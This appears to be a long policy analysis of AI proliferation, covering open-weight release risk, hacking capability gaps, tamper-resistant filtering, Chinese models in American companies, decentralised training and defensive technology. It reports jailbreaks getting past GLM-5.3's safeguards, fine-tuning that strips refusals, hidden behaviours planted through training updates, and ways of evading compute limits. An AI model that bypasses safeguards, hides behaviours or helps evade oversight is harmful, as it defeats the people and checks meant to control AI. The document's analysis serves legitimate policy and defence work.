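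The same reasoning applies to a seizure of power at home. Even if the leaders of a national project kept its best AI for themselves, no official could cut off Congress, the courts and newspapers from open-weight models. But these institutions would still have much less compute than the government. If a newspaper had ten chips and the government had a million, both could run the same model, but the government could run 100,000 times as many copies. An authoritarian ruler could also use a downloaded model to read citizens' messages, and no supplier could object.

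Publishing a model might also calm rivals, since a state has less reason to fear or steal a model it can download. But the leader would give up its technical lead. If an American company published its best model today, the gap of several months between American and Chinese models would disappear, and Chinese laboratories could use the model for their own AI research, though the United States would still have more chips.

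### Measuring what a release adds

The useful way to measure the danger of a release is by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what is already possible. Opponents of a release often point to what the model could help a terrorist do, and supporters answer that the terrorist could already have used a search engine, a textbook or an older model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that existing research was insufficient to measure it well.

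Suppose a group has a 2 percent chance of carrying out a serious attack with the tools it already has, and a 3 percent chance with a new open-weight model. The marginal risk of releasing the model is one percentage point. If an equally capable model is already public, the new one adds no risk, however dangerous it looks in tests. A full account would also subtract the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model.

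Assessing marginal risk can hide the total increase in risk when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose the chance of an attack starts at 2 percent and every new model adds half a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the chance has risen to 7 percent. Measuring every model against the risk on a fixed date would show the total increase, but it would also attribute to the tenth developer the risk added by the other nine.

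OpenAI estimated marginal risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company made gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

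The study is good evidence about gpt-oss because it tested the model an attacker would have, with the safeguards removed. But it is a company's assessment of its own product, and its baseline included Chinese models that other companies had chosen to publish. The reassuring result has not lasted for open-weight models in general. On the index Epoch AI uses, the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141, while Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores about 152. That gap is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

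### How far behind open models are

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends largely on the capability gap between open and closed models, because a closed developer can block misuse that an open one can't. The gap also gives defenders some warning of what everyone will soon be able to do.

AISI measured this gap for hacking in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, then had them attack simulated networks. One required 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper. A long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek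 did not get as far. The networks had no active defenders, so success in them does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

Other measurements give similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's own estimates since 2025, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers GLM-5.3. The most recent measurement is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

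| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

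The tests differ too much to show a trend across the whole table, but AISI thinks the hacking gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July. Open models can still become more dangerous while the gap stays the same. In spring 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and open models have now reached that level.

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an openly available model, on the web browser Firefox, whose programmers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. The model used the published fixes to find the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once,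 the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Closed models can also help with cyberattacks, but their developers try to prevent it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison. It is still a reasonable measure of what the release added for attackers, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can now turn to GLM-5.3. The paper acknowledges that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

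Evidence of real harm is beginning to appear. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws that became known as "Black October", and sees it as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. But he also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. Neither case shows how much open weights contributed, because the bank attacker might have succeeded with another tool, and defenders also use AI to find and disclose flaws.

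### Safeguards that survive tampering

If fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and used automatic filters to remove material related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

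The researchers then tried, as an attacker might, to teach the filtered models what the filtering had left out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. This made them more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks.

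This is the most promising result so far for publishing weights safely, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with a question, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with the right documents therefore gets back some of the help that the filter removed. The experiment also used models far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has about 320 billion weights, and larger models might infer more of the missing information.

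Filtering will probably work less well for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous biological viruses and still have a useful assistant, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. A developer can't easily filter out hacking skills that appear as a by-product of being good at programming. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities grew faster than the company expected.

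### Chinese models inside American companies

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, so many American companies must choose between an expensive closed American model and a cheap open Chinese one. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into how companies choose. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the main website for open models over the preceding year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

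Bot Mutiny summarises how the report's three example companies use the models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the part of the report it reviewed that any of the three companies had broken the law.

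The companies use these models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the best. Many users beyond these three companies have chosen them too. In October, the three most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies to ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost," as quoted in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

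The chairmen compare these models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models could be worse, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into another product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

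The comparison with Huawei is right about tracing but doubtful about replacement. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, although one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace. That is a nuisance, but much less serious than removing radios from thousands of towers. Dependence on a foreign supplier is also weaker when the supplier can't take the product back. If relations with China collapsed, Airbnb's copies of Qwen would keep working, although Airbnb would lose access to the next version.

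The committees have evidence that China wants this kind of dependence. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy that combines cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The committees also worry about how the models behave. Running a model on American servers, as Airbnb does, keeps customers' data away from the model's Chinese developer, but it doesn't remove anything the developer trained into the weights. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. The finding alone doesn't establish whether this was sabotage or an accidental result of training the models to avoid those topics. In either case,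 a programmer who trusted the code would have a security problem.

The chairmen also claim that Americans can no longer assume that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The measurements above still put the gap at around five or six months, but a gap of that size is no longer safe. GLM-5.3 came out only about five months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills, and six months is little time to repair the world's software.

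### Building American open models instead

The House report makes twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. It also calls for an American initiative to build open-weight models. The chairmen want developers of these models to have access to federal computing resources and government agencies to use the models. The Trump administration has considered a milder measure that would require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models.

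American companies already release open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. There is broad support for releasing more. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for companies that publish weights. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) calls for the government to make safer open models a national priority.

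An American alternative to Chinese open-weight models would reduce some threats but not others. Companies would depend less on China, and a hidden flaw from a Chinese developer would reach fewer American products. But criminals could download the American models as easily as the Chinese ones, and even if the American models were harder to misuse, criminals could still use the Chinese ones.

The safest American model to release would roughly equal the best Chinese open-weight model, because it could replace that model while giving attackers almost nothing new. If it were worse, companies would have little reason to switch unless it was much cheaper. If it were much better, it would add risk beyond what existing open models pose and give Chinese laboratories a free improvement. American companies could probably build a model that matches the best Chinese one, since their closed models are months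 ahead. But they would have to publish a new one each time China did, and give it away in competition with their own paid products. This is presumably why the chairmen want the government to help.

### Release by tier or after a delay

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system between publishing everything and publishing nothing, in which the openness of a release depends on a rigorous assessment of its risks. For example, a developer might publish a weak or well-filtered model to everyone, give a more dangerous one to approved researchers, and offer the most dangerous only through its own servers. This makes good sense for one developer, or for one country with an honest regulator. But Özcan and colleagues note that, at present, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

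Delaying the release of the weights is simpler, and Z.ai has tried it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, approved security partners tested the model during that time, and Z.ai then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks, and have set no end date for this restriction.

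The two-week delay did little to make the model itself safer, judging by how easily Anthropic's researchers and others got past its safeguards afterwards. It gave defenders a warning, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a security update. A six-month delay would be more useful, provided nobody else published an equally capable model in the meantime.

That condition is difficult to meet when several countries release models. Suppose an American company develops a dangerous new ability in January, a Chinese company matches it five months later, and a company in a third country matches it ten months later. Each company publishes its weights immediately unless its government imposes a one-year delay.

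| Countries that impose a one-year delay | When the ability first becomes public |
|---|---|
| None | January |
| The United States | June |
| The United States and China | November |
| All three | The following January |

The second row resembles the present situation, except that the leading American companies don't plan to publish their best models at all. Withholding American models still delays misuse by five months, so the argument that it is pointless because China will publish anyway is overstated. But withholding them for longer than five months prevents no further misuse and only keeps American open-weight models off the market while companies adopt Chinese ones.

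Chinese restraint would add another five months of delay in this example, and perhaps more, because developers elsewhere often build on Chinese weights, as Anysphere did, instead of starting from scratch. Several countries could adopt a rule that nobody publishes a model more dangerous than those already public. This would let American companies match Chinese releases, and if everyone followed it, the danger from open models would grow only through better tools and fine-tuning. If one country broke the rule, it would permanently raise the limit for all the others.

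Z.ai's delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees a reason for caution, and the Chinese government has its own banks and power stations to protect from hackers. If Beijing restricts foreign access to China's best models, it may do so to charge for them or to keep an advantage, but attackers elsewhere would also have to wait longer for new capabilities. American companies that have built products on free Chinese models would then have to pay for the next version, find an American replacement or keep using the old one.

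## Training models across many scattered sites

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but training its successor usually takes a company with a huge cluster of chips. Some developers want to spread training across many sites, including volunteers' computers, so that no single company or government can control AI or shut it down. This would also make it harder for governments to find and limit dangerous training.

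*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company training a model across several of its own data centres and a community training one over the internet with nobody in central control. The techniques overlap, but the companies have far more compute.

### Why training usually happens in one place

During training, thousands of chips each process a different part of a batch of text and calculate how the weights should change to predict it better. They then combine their results, so every chip starts the next step with the same weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the chips have to update each other several times a second.

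Suppose a model has 10 billion weights that take up two bytes each. A full update is then 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that connections inside modern data centres carry at least 400 gigabits a second. At that speed, the same update would take at most 0.4 seconds. If the calculations for each step take five seconds, chips that exchange updates over the internet are idle 97 percent of the time.

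Larger models and slower connections make this much worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training this way over home connections would take 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

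1. Every site starts with a copy of the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round and sends that total change.
4. The system averages the changes and uses the result to update the shared model. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so that the model keeps moving in directions that several rounds have agreed on.
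5. Every site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

The total change after 500 steps is the same size as the update from one step, so sites reduce the data they send by sending updates less often. The table continues the example above for a training run of 100,000 steps.

| Sites exchange updates | Number of exchanges | Time spent exchanging | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100,000 | 185 days | 191 days |
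| Every 500 steps | 200 | 9 hours | 6 days |

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight groups of chips and produced a model that predicted text slightly better than one trained in the normal way with the same amount of data and computation. But their largest model had only 400 million weights, and the method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Rahman compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. Drawing on later experiments, Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run among eight sites is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single cluster.

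Researchers have since made the exchanges smaller and less disruptive. A site can round off the numbers it sends, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. It can also send the model in pieces while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the newest version, in which the sites don't wait for each other. A central program merges the updates once enough sites have sent theirs, and a site that breaks down catches up later.

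### What people have trained over the internet

The American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on chips lent by companies and individuals around the world. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls it the first globally trained language model with 10 billion weights. Each contributor's chips typically trained separately for 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging updates. The table compares INTELLECT-1 with later models, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

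| Model | Year | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with powerful enough chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone, mostly with consumer chips |

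Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that the model's contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Compression like this would cut each exchange in the example above from 160 seconds to a second or two. Compared with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, the model did slightly better on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6 percent) and slightly worse on several other tests. But LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. Each contributor was also expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few hobbyists own.

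The training of Pluralis-8B was closer to the ideal of volunteers using ordinary computers. *Agora* (2026), a paper from Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors trained it in 40 days, joining and leaving as they liked. Each held only one part of the model, so nobody had the full weights.

Prime Intellect has changed direction. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), it took an existing model with 32 billion weights and improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its best answers. This suits scattered computers because they can produce the attempts separately, and more than 800 took part. But the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place. In October 2026 it was promoting a coding agent. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the agent rewrote its own software using the Chinese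 model GLM-5.3.

### How far behind the frontier these models are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in these internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around mid-2031.

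The models in the table suggest slower progress. Covenant-72B came about fifteen months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, which only keeps pace with the frontier. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but in May 2026 Rahman still listed Covenant-72B as the largest published run of its type.

Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger runs and that finding enough chips will be harder. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has equipment worth about $30 billion, and that much spent on AI chips would have been enough to train a frontier model in 2025. A community that wants to reach the frontier will therefore probably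 have to pay its contributors, as Covenant-72B's developers did, and find a way to recover the money.

### Companies that link their own data centres

At present, large companies' ability to link their own sites matters more for rivalry between states. These companies already have enough chips for frontier training but struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run, which would need more power than the largest American power plant can produce. The run would use 23 sites near existing gas plants, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

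Each training step would take about five seconds, and the sites could exchange their updates in less than a quarter of a second. They could therefore synchronise at every step without DiLoCo, and training would take at most 5 percent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

Companies have already tried some forms of multi-site training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion weights on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Google also used the Decoupled DiLoCo method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Smaller customers can now buy a similar service. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes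 a commercial system that joins two sites 83 kilometres apart.

Most companies still prefer one large campus, which is simpler to run. Meta trained its Muse models with the help of a gigawatt-scale cluster called Prometheus, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). But *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres.

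Linking sites would help the United States get around local power shortages. It might also help China, which has few of the largest data centres, combine smaller ones. In Google's tests, mixing older and newer chips in the same run didn't make the model worse, which would be useful to a country that can't buy enough of the newest chips. But linking sites doesn't create more chips, so export controls would still limit how much China could train.

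### Harder to attack, and harder to stop

An attacker who destroyed one of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would remove about 4 percent of the project's computing capacity on average. If the company used Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites could keep training. In a simulation with many hardware failures, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for the normal method. Random failures are easier to withstand than a planned attack on many sites and the cables between them, but a scattered project would still be harder to sabotage than a single campus.

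A government that knows its AI project can survive an attack has less reason to strike first. But scattering training across many sites would weaken mutual assured AI malfunction and Plan A's threat against a cheating country's data centres. A rival that could no longer stop a project with a limited attack might give up trying to stop it, or plan a much larger attack.

A company that owns all the sites can still easily stop a dangerous training run by ordering them to shut down. A volunteer network may have nobody with that authority. If testers found halfway through that a model was learning to deceive them, they could ask contributors to leave, but those who disagreed could continue. Present networks still depend partly on central services. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, and a validator program selected which updates to use. The authorities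 could have interrupted the run by acting against either, at least until the contributors found a replacement.

Open participation also lets in saboteurs. Lidin and colleagues describe how the validator checked samples of contributors' work to see whether it improved the model, and how the system limited the influence of unusually large updates. These checks should catch crude sabotage but seem less likely to catch an update that improves the model on ordinary text while also teaching it a hidden behaviour.

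Theft becomes easier when every site has a full copy of the weights, as in DiLoCo. If a spy has a 1 percent chance of stealing the model from any one site in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of 23 sites is about 21 percent. Pluralis' method avoids this problem by giving each contributor only part of the model. That protection disappears if the developers later publish the weights, as Covenant-72B's developers did.

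Community training could also check a government or company that tried to keep the best AI for itself. This check is weak for now because existing open-weight models are much better than a community model that only matches a model from 2023. Community training would become more valuable if companies stopped publishing weights. The Decentralization Research Center mapped alternatives to concentrated AI in October 2026 and argues that these alternatives don't depend on matching the frontier, though it found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

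### Limits on compute become harder to enforce

Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California has transparency rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶. These rules still apply when a developer spreads training across many sites, but a government may not know it is happening. It can find a frontier data centre through satellite images and electricity records, whereas a small site looks like any other business.

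Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated this problem under MIRI's own draft treaty, which would require registration of all but very small groups of chips. The simulation suggests that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training using only sites too small to register. At the scale of the European threshold, this would cost about three times as much as training in one place, and the added cost grows with larger models. No developer has a good reason to pay that today, but one facing a ban might. The results extrapolate a long way from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so they are much less certain for the largest runs.

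Scattering chips makes training less efficient, which gives an agreement such as Plan A some protection. If it wasted two-thirds of the chips' work, the hidden project in the earlier illustration, which has 1.5 percent of the world's compute, would need eleven years instead of five. The real delay would probably be shorter, because using AI systems to do research at separate sites wastes much less compute than training a model across them.

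A company's own linked data centres are easy to see, but counting chips site by site would be misleading. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt project would look like 23 medium-sized data centres, none larger than 800 megawatts. A domestic regulator could ask the company for the total, but a foreign intelligence agency would have to work out whether the sites were training one model or serving customers separately. A mistake could cause a false alarm that starts a crisis.

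Some experts think these developments will eventually defeat attempts to govern AI through compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", and warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect such training. It cites the sceptic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing. Some developers' sole aim is to widen access. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says compute gives governments strong leverage because so few organisations have enough of it, and that a decentralised method "attacks this bottleneck directly".

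Mueller's argument seems too strong as long as frontier training needs specialised chips that only a few companies make. A government that can't watch every site can still track the chips. Because scattered training is inefficient, it needs more chips, which makes a national register harder to evade. It also needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment in many places, any of whom could report it. Rahman expects registers and rewards for whistleblowers to work well against private groups but less well against states, whose employees abroad are harder to reach. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, because the exchanges between sites are small and easy to disguise.

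The strongest version of a register would use chips with built-in location verification. Current chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers can't add it to many of the chips they have already sold. Those chips will remain useful for years, and Decoupled DiLoCo makes it easier to combine them with newer ones, so the longer governments wait, the more chips they will be unable to track.

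## Building defences before dangerous capabilities spread

Open-weight models and decentralised training both make it harder to limit who has dangerous capabilities. If these capabilities are going to spread anyway, a government can try to get defences in place first. For example, it might pay programmers to fix security flaws in hospital software before criminals have an AI model that can exploit them. Companies could still build powerful AI on this path, but defenders would get the tools they need earlier and attackers would get theirs later.

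### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea differential technological development. As Big Think explains it, society should speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it. Suppose cheap tools for designing viruses would normally arrive in 2029 and good systems for detecting outbreaks in 2032, leaving the world exposed for three years. If extra funding brought the detection systems forward by two years and restrictions delayed the design tools by one, both would arrive in 2030.

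Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They favour defences such as vaccines, as well as safety technologies and substitutes. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a better method for detecting deception in AI models would. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, do the same job with less risk.

Building defences first is less demanding than banning a technology, because a delay only has to last until the defence is ready. But someone has to predict which technologies will help defenders more, and many help both sides. AI that designs proteins speeds up research on vaccines and could also speed up research on pathogens. The word "defensive" is also vague. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, asks, "Defensive of who, from what?" Governments can present surveillance and censorship as defence.

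### Buterin's preference for decentralised defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, addresses part of this objection by asking who would control a defence. He calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". An air filter protects the people in a room whoever governs the country, whereas a network of surveillance cameras protects them only if its operators are honest. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he argues that the people in charge of protection can be a source of danger. One of his examples is that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air.

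| | Differential technology development | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed up** | Safety technologies, defences and safer substitutes | Defences that people can use without trusting a central authority |
| **Examples** | Vaccines, systems for detecting outbreaks | Open-source vaccines, air filters, software with mathematical proofs of security |
| **Hold back** | Technologies that increase risk, until defences are ready | Risky forms of superintelligence, with stronger limits as a fallback |

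Many of the projects Buterin supports, such as open-source vaccines, have no obvious business model because anyone can copy them. He therefore wants new ways to fund them, including one in which jurors compare the value of pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others.

One criticism of Buterin's original proposal is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, society won't have time to build all these defences, so it must also slow down dangerous AI. Buterin found this criticism especially convincing and responded with two fallback measures.

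The milder one is legal liability for harm caused by AI. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what to do with a model, and extend liability to the companies that offer or develop it. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If a company left its servers unprotected and an AI used them to launch an attack, the company could owe damages to the victims. This would encourage better security everywhere, but a small company might be unable to afford the security or the damages.

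If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could exempt its own army. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack estimates in his case for pacing, AI research would run at a tenth to a third of its normal speed.

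The soft pause fits awkwardly with Buterin's dislike of central control, because any of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. It would also need chips that a determined government couldn't tamper with. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

### How to judge whether a technology favours defence

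The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. One measure is how much an attacker has to spend for each dollar the defender spends. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance can shift as both sides spend more, even if their spending stays equal.

If a country builds a wall along half its border, an invading army can go round it. Doubling the wall's length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful. Higher spending on both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because they can concentrate on the gaps, and helps defenders later, once they have closed them.

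Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*. Each side finds flaws at random, so attackers can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defenders have missed. In a program with 100 flaws, attackers have 9 secret flaws if each side finds 10. The number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if both find them all.

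This formula treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In practice, customers install a fix after the software company publishes it, sometimes months after. In the meantime, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The table extends the example to a customer that is slow to install fixes, assuming that attackers can use every flaw the customer has not yet repaired.

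| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Customer installs fixes at once | 10% of fixes not yet installed | 40% of fixes not yet installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Better tools for finding flaws eventually make the customer who installs fixes fastest completely safe. The slowest customer is about three times worse off than at the start, even when defenders have found every flaw, because attackers learn about another weakness from each published fix. Installing fixes faster would help slow customers much more than better tools for finding flaws.

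A head start also helps defenders. If they get a powerful tool first and find 90 of 100 flaws while attackers have found only 10, attackers can expect to have just one flaw that defenders missed. Defenders also benefit if both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws. But programmers keep adding new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

The pattern holds only for technologies where defenders can cover every weak point and each point is safe once covered. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, although defence against drone swarms might.

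### Project Glasswing's head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

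Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 flaws and fixed them. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) that attackers can never use those flaws again. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models including Mythos had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from building a working attack that exploits it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to build attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The plausible range is wide, from three to thirteen months, but the improvement is clear.

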